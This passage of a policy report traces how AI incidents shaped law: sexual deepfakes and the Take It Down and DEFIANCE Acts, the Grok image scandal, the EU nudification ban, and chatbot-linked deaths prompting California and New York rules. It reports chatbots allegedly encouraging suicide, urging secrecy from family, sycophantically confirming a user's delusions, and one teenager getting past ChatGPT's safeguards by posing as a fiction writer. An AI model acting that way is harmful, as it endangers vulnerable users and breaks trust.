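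The stalled proposals had the same incident behind them as the February ruling, and the Senate bill had an earlier start. But each proposal would have created a new duty, while the ruling only confirmed an existing one.

The state laws now face pressure from federal politicians as well as from the courts. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Days earlier, 36 state attorneys general, including New Hampshire's, had urged Congress not to override such laws.

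### Ratings

| What followed the calls | Rating | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling of February 2024 | Accelerated | Fairly high; the time saved is unknown |
| Penalties on Kramer and Lingo under older laws | Triggered | High |
| Technology companies' accord | Independent | Moderate; "cited" is defensible |
| State election-deepfake laws, taken together | Cited | Low; "accelerated" may fit some states |

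## Sexual deepfakes from 2023 to 2026

A 2019 study found that 96% of deepfake videos online were nonconsensual pornography, according to IBTimes UK's *Deepfake Lawsuit Rights Strengthened as US Senate Passes Durbin's 'DEFIANCE Act'*. "Nudification" apps have since let anyone with a phone turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude. Congress has never passed a law on election deepfakes, but in 2025 it made publishing sexual ones a federal crime, with only two votes against in the House and none in the Senate.

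### The school cases in Westfield and Aledo

In October 2023, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys at the school had used AI to make fake nude images of them. One of the girls was 14-year-old Francesca Mani. She and her mother, Dorota, thought the school had responded far too mildly, and they began to campaign for new laws.

The same month, a boy at Aledo High School in Texas copied ordinary photos of Elliston Berry, also 14, and several of her friends from social media. He turned the photos into nudes with an AI app and spread them on Snapchat. Berry's mother, Anna McAdams, tried for months to get Snapchat to remove the images. The company removed them more than eight months after they appeared, and only after the office of Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, contacted it.

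A month earlier, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo had learned that fake nudes of them were circulating. Together, the school cases look more like one of Kingdon's indicators than a single focusing event. Westfield and Aledo stood out in the United States largely because two families were willing to talk about them publicly and had the attention of politicians.

Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024 with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and both girls helped launch it. Berry and her mother testified at a Senate committee hearing in Dallas later that month. Cruz argued that it should not take a phone call from a senator to get such an image removed. In March 2025 Berry was Melania Trump's guest at the president's address to Congress. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact* also lists survivors of fake images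 among the bill's supporters.

So the girls were central to the campaign, but the text of the Act is better evidence of what they changed.

### What the Take It Down Act requires

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent. The crime covers real images and "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real images.

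Publishing an image of an adult is a crime only if it causes harm or is intended to, and if the image is not a matter of public concern. If the image shows a minor, the publisher must intend to humiliate or harass the child, or to arouse someone. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish an image is also a crime, but making a fake and keeping it private is not.

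The Act also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Congress gave platforms a year to set up a request process, so this duty took effect on 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it. Platforms aren't liable for removing lawful material in good faith, and civil liberties groups warned that many would simply delete whatever people complained about.

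The removal duty fits the Aledo case closely, since Berry's family had spent months asking for the images to be removed. The crime fits less well because classmates made the images in both schools, and federal prosecutors rarely charge minors.

### Bills and laws from before October 2023

An obvious objection is that laws on intimate images were already on their way. The dates largely support it.

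| Date | Bill or law | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Virginia law | Made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes |
| 2019 | California law | Let victims of sexual deepfakes sue |
| 2022 | Federal law | Let victims sue over real intimate images |
| May 2023 | Bill by Representative Joseph Morelle | Proposed a federal crime and a right to sue for sexual deepfakes |
| September 2023 | Texas law takes effect | Made sexual deepfake videos a crime |
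| September 2023 | New York law | Made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes |

Georgia, Hawaii and Minnesota had also made sharing sexual deepfakes a crime by then. *Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery on Your Platform* (2025), by the law firm ZwillGen, describes the Take It Down Act as building on the momentum of state laws. The Act borrows its definition of an intimate image from the 2022 federal law. The proposal to make publishing sexual deepfakes a federal crime therefore already existed, and the school cases cannot have triggered it.

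But Morelle's bill had made no progress before the school cases, and neither it nor Klobuchar's older bill on real intimate images required platforms to remove anything. American copyright law had used a version of removal on request since 1998, but nobody had come close to applying it to intimate images in federal law. Without Berry's months of trouble with Snapchat, Congress might well have passed a criminal law that placed no duties on platforms. The Act as a whole rates as "accelerated", and the removal duty alone as "triggered".

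Mani's campaign also led to a law in Mani's home state of New Jersey, which in April 2025 made it a crime to create or share deceptive deepfakes for certain harmful purposes. Many states had already acted, so New Jersey would probably have done so eventually even without the campaign.

### The Taylor Swift images and the DEFIANCE Act

Fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X on 24 January 2024, three days after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. One post drew more than 45 million views in the about 17 hours before X removed it. X then blocked searches for her name for a couple of days. The White House called the images alarming and urged Congress to act.

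Six days after the images spread, Senator Dick Durbin and three colleagues introduced the DEFIANCE Act (the Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act). It would extend the 2022 right to sue over real images to cover fakes. Under the current version, as summarized in Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, victims could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexually explicit deepfake of them without consent, or who had one and intended to share it. They could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the fake was connected to assault, stalking or harassment. They would have ten years to sue from the time they discovered the image or turned 18, whichever came later.

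Durbin and his colleagues could move so quickly because they were adding to an existing law, and Morelle had already proposed a similar right. The Swift images probably determined the bill's timing but not its contents.

The Senate passed the bill in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. The Senate passed it again by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026, after an outcry over sexual images made with the chatbot Grok, as Roll Call's *Paris Hilton joins House advocates behind deepfakes bill* (2026) reported. Yet the bill did not fit the Grok case well. Representative Laurel Lee, a Republican backer, stressed that it was "not a cause of action against a tech company". On her reading, a woman could sue the person who used Grok to undress her in an image, but not the company that ran Grok.

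House Speaker Mike Johnson said he was "certainly in favor of it", according to Garcia in *AOC’s bill to ban deepfake AI porn passed the Senate*. The House had still not voted by late November 2026, although the bill had 70 co-sponsors there, half from each party, according to UA.News' *Paris Hilton urges US House to pass deepfake bill*. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relayed a claim that Republican leaders were holding the bill back to deny its House sponsor, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a success before a possible run for president. The claim comes from unnamed sources and doesn't easily explain why the 2024 version also failed.

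The DEFIANCE Act fared differently from the Take It Down Act, although both passed the Senate without opposition and the DEFIANCE Act had much bigger events behind it. A Republican led the Take It Down Act in the Senate and the First Lady lobbied for it, while the best-known sponsors of the DEFIANCE Act are Democrats. With Republicans in control of the House, that probably mattered more than the size of the scandal.

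### How many sexualised images Grok made

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. Users can ask Grok's account on X to alter a photo, and Grok posts the result publicly. The Independent dates the photo-editing feature to 29 December 2025. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and huge numbers of users began asking for photos of women, and sometimes children, wearing bikinis or less.

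*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through one AI model that picked out images of women and another that judged whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the total, or about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

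The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, reached a higher figure with a broader definition. It sampled 20,000 images at random and counted an image as sexual if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluids. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images, or 65%, met this definition. At that rate, roughly three million of the 4.6 million images Grok made over about 11 days would be sexual.

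The centre also estimated that 23,000 images sexualised children, based on just 101 such images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) separately analysed over 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them, which suggests the centre's estimate of the overall scale is about right.

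None of these figures is a count of victims. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* points out that the centre did not assess whether people had agreed to the edits. Some users, like Musk, were altering pictures of themselves. The 1.8 million figure is the best to use because it is based on a narrower definition and a much larger sample. Even a small fraction of it would exceed the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted at its peak in 2023.

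### X's restrictions and the national blocks

On 8 January X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying users, which cut the number of images sharply. Futurism noted that paying users could still undress people in images. On 14 January X stopped anyone from using the account to put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also said it would block such images in countries where they were illegal.

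A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Before the scandal, xAI had been allowing more sexual content, adding a "Spicy Mode" for adult content the previous August, according to TechSpot. That makes it very unlikely that X would have imposed the January limits without the outcry.

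Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, and both restored access within about a month, after X promised better safeguards. Authorities in France, India, Australia, Brazil and several other countries began investigations. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal case against X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened its own two weeks later under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

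### The UK's offences

British ministers promised to act quickly, and they could because Parliament had already passed the legislation. Sharing a sexual deepfake had been a crime in England and Wales since January 2024, under the Online Safety Act. In June 2025 Parliament also made it an offence to create one, but the government hadn't yet brought that offence into force when the Grok images appeared. It did so on 6 February 2026. This is a clear case of "accelerated", since only the starting date was still undecided.

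The UK's plan to ban nudification tools themselves is also older than the Grok scandal. The government announced it on 18 December 2025, 11 days before Grok's editing feature came out, as part of a strategy on violence against women and girls. According to Geo News' *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'*, child protection advocates, including the Children's Commissioner for England, had been calling for a complete ban. The scandal may have helped the plan through Parliament, and it led to further proposals. IAPP's *MEPs reach preliminary political agreement on AI omnibus* describes amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill, proposed after the Grok images, that would stop AI tools from producing illegal content.

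### The EU ban

The EU had also moved to criminalize the sharing of sexual deepfakes before the Grok incident. In February 2024, about two weeks after the Swift images, negotiators agreed on a directive that requires member states to make it a crime, as Tweakers' *EU komt met wet die maken en verspreiden van deepfakeporno expliciet verbiedt* reported. The Commission had proposed the directive in March 2022, so neither incident can have prompted it. But the directive is aimed at individuals, and member states have until 2027 to apply it.

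A ban on the AI systems themselves was new. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant mainly to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. The proposal did not include the ban, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In mid-January 2026, at the height of the Grok scandal, the European Parliament announced that it would seek one, according to Eunews. In March the member states and the Parliament each added a version of the ban to their positions on the package. Michael McNamara, one of the members of Parliament leading work on the package, told RTÉ that Parliament was calling for an explicit ban "for the first time".

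The final text is also broad enough to cover Grok, a general chatbot that a ban aimed only at nudification apps would have missed. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the text bans AI systems intended to generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems made for other purposes if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider hasn't taken adequate safety measures. Some of the January images might still fall outside the ban, because altering a picture doesn't count as manipulation if it doesn't further expose intimate parts already shown.

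The scandal also came when the AI Act was already open for amendment, and legislators were in a hurry because some of the duties they wanted to delay were due to start in August 2026. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP who helped design the ban, thought the Commission lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem through the platforms. He told Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* that he had decided to "tackle the technology behind it" instead. The episode resembles Kingdon's account of a policy window, except that no bill had been prepared long in advance. Without the Grok scandal, the EU might have copied the British ban later, but there is little sign that it was about to.

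The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. It is too soon to judge the ban, but it will be much harder to enforce against sites run from outside the EU than against X.

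### Ratings

| Event | What followed | Rating | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westfield and Aledo | Take It Down Act as a whole | Accelerated | Fairly high |
| Aledo | The Act's 48-hour removal duty | Triggered | Moderate; copyright law offered a model |
| Westfield | New Jersey's law of 2025 | Accelerated | Low |
| Swift images | First DEFIANCE bill, not enacted | Accelerated | Moderate |
| Grok images | Senate's second vote for the DEFIANCE Act | Accelerated | Moderate; it had passed the bill before |
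| Swift images | EU directive of 2024 | Independent | High |
| Grok images | X's limits on image editing | Triggered | High |
| Grok images | Start of the UK offence of creating sexual deepfakes | Accelerated | High |
| Grok images | UK plan to ban nudification tools | Independent | Fairly high for the decision; its passage may have been quicker |
| Grok images | EU ban on AI systems | Triggered | Fairly high |

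## Suicides and other deaths linked to chatbots, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, relatives have blamed chatbots for several users' suicides and at least one murder. American states have responded with rules on what chatbots may write, particularly to children.

No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths. The companies behind one chatbot settled the best-known early lawsuit before trial, and the main cases against OpenAI are still pending. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from complaints that lawyers wrote to win a case, and from companies that deny responsibility.

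### A Belgian man and the Chai app

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man in his thirties, whom it called Pierre. He had become very anxious about climate change and had spent about six weeks confiding in Eliza, a chatbot on the Chai app. His widow found the conversations after his death and said that without them he would still be alive.

In the disturbing excerpts that La Libre published, the chatbot presented itself as a rival to his wife. He was in distress before he started using the app, and the excerpts can't establish what he would have done without it.

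One of Chai's founders said the company had added a message offering help to users who discussed suicide. A Belgian minister called for clearer rules on who was responsible, but the family does not appear to have sued and no law followed directly. Italy had issued its order against Replika, another companion chatbot, almost two months earlier.

### Sewell Setzer III and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months on Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play characters, and had become attached to one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its founders, and Google. Google had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology. Most people learned of the death from the lawsuit.

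Garcia alleged that the chatbot drew her son into a sexual attachment and dismissed his references to suicide. The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots*, an opinion piece supporting legislation, quotes a message from the complaint that reads like encouragement of suicide. The New York Times published other messages in which the chatbot told him not to hurt himself. Nobody disputes that the conversations took place, but the two sides disagreed about their effect on him.

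Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as speech that users had a right to receive. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case continue. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the judge treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims concerned particular design features, and was not prepared to hold that its output was protected speech. American law often lets people sue over a defective product without proving that the maker was careless, so treating the chatbot as a product was a significant win for Garcia. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot caused her son's death.

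In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will hear the evidence in her case. The companies did not disclose the terms.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family find out and presented itself as the only one who understood him.

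According to the complaint, ChatGPT brought up suicide about six times as often as Adam did, and OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but the conversations continued. *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a newsletter by Orlins that strongly sides with the family, repeats these figures.

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. In its reply to the court that November, the company attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product and noted that its terms forbid users to seek advice on self-harm (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). According to OpenAI, Adam had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11 and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the reply "disturbing"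 and said Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards by saying he was developing a character for a story. Even if this is true, it may not answer the complaint, because ChatGPT could have given him dangerous information between those referrals. The court has kept the full logs sealed, so outsiders can't easily judge which side's account is fairer.

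Adam's parents mainly argue that ChatGPT was a defective product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains their claim that it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service". If a court agrees that it is a service rather than a product, the product claims could fail before anyone decides what caused Adam's death.

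The case is still pending. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court put it under joint management with 11 others, in an order titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Lanier Law Firm, which helps lead the litigation for the plaintiffs, counted 19 suits by August (*Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*).

### Other deaths and lawsuits

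Many of the dead were adults, including the Belgian man. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful death claims in the motion to join the cases, over people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. But the strictest chatbot laws protect only minors, because legislators found it much easier to agree on restrictions for children.

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut with a history of alcohol abuse, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his estate's suit as a duplicate of her estate's, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not rule on whether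 ChatGPT had contributed to either death.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced new protections for teenagers. His parents sued the company in San Francisco in October 2026, as LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reported. They allege that ChatGPT had access to his age, spent three months leading him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism, and alerted nobody when he asked about ending his life, 23 days before his death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, filed two more suits against OpenAI at the same time. These are also allegations, but the timing of his death will make it harder for OpenAI to rely on the changes it made after the Raine lawsuit.

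### Whether chatbots cause such deaths

The number of known cases is very weak evidence of whether chatbots increase the suicide rate. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users sent it messages each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at the world average of roughly nine per 100,000 people a year, about 70,000 would die each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. This figure is rough because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population, but it is far larger than the number of lawsuits. Some people who die by suicide will have discussed it with a chatbot just because so many people use one.

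The individual conversations are better evidence, but not conclusive. The Raines point out that OpenAI dropped self-harm from its list of forbidden topics in February 2025. Adam's chats rose from a few dozen a day in January to a few hundred in April, and the share about self-harm rose tenfold. The timing fits their claim that the looser rules drew him in, but he would probably also have talked about suicide more if his condition was getting worse for other reasons.

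A chatbot could plausibly make a crisis worse by agreeing with the user too readily. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and it can arise because companies train chatbots partly on users' approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model in many of the lawsuits, because the update made it too flattering. On the day the Raines sued, the company conceded that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Microsoft had found a similar weakness in Bing two years earlier.

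Chatbots may also prevent some deaths. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 students who used Replika, and 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and could not include people who had died, so it can't establish whether chatbots prevent deaths.

Chatbots probably contributed to at least some of these deaths, because getting agreement and harmful information for months surely leaves a person in crisis worse off. It is much less certain that any of these people would have lived without the chatbot. Nobody has good evidence on whether chatbots raise or lower the total number of suicides.

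### What OpenAI and Character.AI changed

The companies often announced new protections within days of a lawsuit or a hearing.

| Date | Lawsuit, hearing or bill | Company's change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces crisis messages and stricter filters for minors the same day |
| 9 December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Three days later it describes a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls |
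| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI says the same day that parental controls are coming, and a week later promises them within a month |
| 16 September 2025 | Parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI says it will estimate users' ages and stop discussing suicide with minors |
| 29 September 2025 | – | OpenAI releases parental controls |
| 28 October 2025 | Senators introduce the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for minors | A day later, Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for minors |
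| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle with Garcia | OpenAI starts to predict ages on ChatGPT |
| August 2026 | – | OpenAI releases a version of ChatGPT for teenagers |

Character.AI made the most drastic change. From 25 November 2025, it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, which had been the app's main attraction. The company attributed the decision to news reports and questions from regulators. It could have made the change at any time since its launch, so the deaths and the publicity about them almost certainly caused it.

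OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and get a warning if the system detects signs of acute distress. The controls fit the Raines' complaint well, but they only work if the parent knows about them and the teenager accepts the link, which may not happen if the teenager is hiding something. Age prediction covers more users because it estimates whether a person is under 18 from how they use ChatGPT.

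OpenAI would probably have released some parental controls eventually, since social media companies already offered them. But it released them five weeks after the lawsuit, which suggests that the case at least sped up their release. However, Thubron notes that the company relaxed some restrictions on mental health conversations a month after introducing others.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence. The Wall Street Journal revealed after the shooting that employees had discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent threat.

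Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. In a letter to the government later that month, OpenAI said it had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, so that a user need not have discussed a target, a method and a time. It said it would have reported the account under the new criteria, and it promised Canadian police a direct contact.

OpenAI changed its rules on telling the police, and the shooting best explains when and how it announced the change. The company had already said in August 2025 that it might report imminent threats against other people, but that it was not reporting users at risk of self-harm, out of respect for their privacy. The shooting also differs from the suicides because the main complaint was about information OpenAI had not shared, rather than what the chatbot had written.

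### California's laws of 2025 and 2026

California's first chatbot safety law, SB 243, was prompted more by Sewell Setzer's death than by Adam Raine's. State senator Steve Padilla introduced it in January 2025, three months after Garcia's lawsuit and more than two months before Adam died. Garcia campaigned for the bill, and Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

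The law covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. It excludes customer service bots and some others. The company that operates a companion chatbot must:

- tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- follow and publish a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service
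- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct
- report to the state every year, from July 2027, how often it has referred users to crisis services

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

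A few hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. According to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*, it would have banned companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. No company could easily guarantee that, because chatbots sometimes produce text that their makers tried to prevent. Newsom wrote that the bill might unintentionally stop minors from using chatbots at all. The Raine lawsuit, filed seven weeks earlier, had been national news. A child's death had made him willing to regulate chatbots but not to accept what he saw as a ban.

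Newsom went much further on 10 September 2026, when he signed SB 1119, which legislators had named Adam's Law. Maria Raine brought a photograph of her son to the signing. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the bill while it was still fighting her family in court.

The new law replaces SB 243's requirements for minors. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, operators must check users' ages or treat everyone as a child. Before releasing a new companion chatbot that children can use, they must assess and reduce its risks to children. By default, a child can use a chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day, gets no push notifications, and talks to a chatbot that mostly can't remember earlier conversations. Only a parent can change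 these settings. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* adds that independent auditors must check whether companies comply.

Parts of the law follow the Raine case closely. According to the Los Angeles Times, it requires operators to notify parents in certain cases when a child threatens self-harm, and the Raines say they had no idea what their son was telling ChatGPT. But AB 1064 reached the legislature in February 2025, before Adam's death, and its supporters were likely to try again anyway. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children's technology, also agreed to sponsor a ballot measure on the subject, which gave legislators another reason to pass a law.

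### What the New York law bans

New York's law on companion chatbots was the first such state law to take effect, on 5 November 2025. Governor Hochul had proposed it in her budget that January. Article 47 of the state's business law requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services (EIN Presswire, *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*). Operators must also remind users every three hours that the chatbot is not human.

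The deaths were one reason for this law. A New York State Senate page mentions "recent news stories" about the consequences of using chatbots for company. It also refers to a bill that state senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced in the 2024 session, which ended before Garcia's lawsuit. New York was therefore already interested in regulating chatbots, although the suicide protocol fits the Setzer case well.

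In January 2026 Gonzalez introduced a much stricter bill for minors, developed with the state's attorney general and Common Sense Media. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, said lawmakers had to regulate chatbots to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Both chambers passed it unanimously, and Hochul signed it on 28 October.

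The law, the new Article 48, covers nearly any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation in ordinary language, including ChatGPT. It lists 12 kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not offer to anyone under 18, or to anyone they haven't confirmed is an adult. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* goes through them. A chatbot may not:

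- suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions
- claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or act as an authority figure
- present its output as a personal opinion or an emotional appeal
- use flattery or sycophancy
- ask emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to what the user wrote
- use personal or health information from earlier sessions
- encourage suicide, self-harm, or illegal drug or alcohol use
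- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from adults and professionals

The other provisions include a ban on sexually explicit content and on making a chatbot more engaging in ways that override its safeguards.

New York's AI chatbot child safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies must offer at least one way to prove age that does not rely entirely on government identification. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*, and companies may have to delete data they collected illegally and the models they trained on it.

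### The objection that the law is too vague

Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Meta, says the law could force companies to keep minors away from "tutoring tools, homework help, coding assistants" and career platforms (Stieber, 2026, *New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children*). The group also thinks the law's vague wording may violate the First Amendment. The Business Council warned in a lobbying memo against the bill, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, that it would effectively ban minors from useful technology.

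These groups stand to gain from weaker rules, but they are right that some of the wording is vague. The law does not define "flattery" or "sycophancy", so a company can't be sure whether its chatbot may tell a struggling student that an essay is excellent. A tutoring program that plays a teacher might count as an authority figure. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told the Associated Press that several categories were broadly worded or undefined. She said this left it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", as Boston 25 News reported.

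The prediction that minors will lose access to learning tools is more doubtful. The law bans ways of talking rather than subjects, and a chatbot can explain algebra without claiming to be a friend. Companies also have good reasons to keep teenage users. *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots and 59% used ChatGPT. OpenAI says most teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for schoolwork and other practical tasks.

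Still, a small company that can't afford to test for 12 banned features may well prefer to exclude minors, just as Character.AI barred them from open-ended chat after far less specific pressure. The attorney general could reduce this risk by defining the terms in regulations, although the start date was only two months after the signing. California's law seems easier to follow because it exempts certain educational chatbots and mostly specifies which settings and procedures companies must use.

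Courts have not settled whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. The judge in Garcia's case was not ready to treat it as protected speech, but that was at an early stage of one lawsuit. If a higher court does protect it, New York will struggle to defend a ban on "personal opinions", though the ban on encouraging suicide should be much easier to defend.

### The lawsuits by eight states

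On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and that the chatbot encouraged users to harm themselves or others. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reported that they also accuse the company of creating a public nuisance and want damages, civil penalties and changes to how ChatGPT treats young users.

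Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* notes that the complaints refer to the wrongful death suits by families. They also cover other issues, including medical advice, the collection of children's data and the security incidents of 2026, so it is hard to attribute them to any one death. OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many competing products lack. According to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*, many of the allegations may predate the teenage version of ChatGPT that the company released in August.

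Florida sued first, in June. Its attorney general had opened a criminal investigation in April into ChatGPT's alleged role in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reported that OpenAI has denied any connection.

All of these states are using consumer protection and nuisance laws that predate ChatGPT, so their officials, like those in Italy and South Korea, could act without waiting for new laws. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for Congress.

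### The GUARD Act and other federal action

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested and monitored their chatbots' effects on children. No rule appears to have come out of this inquiry. On 16 September, Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban companies from offering companion chatbots to minors, require them to verify users' ages, and make it a crime to offer minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct or encourage self-harm. The Judiciary Committee approved it by 22 votes to none on 30 April 2026, with parents of dead and injured children attending.

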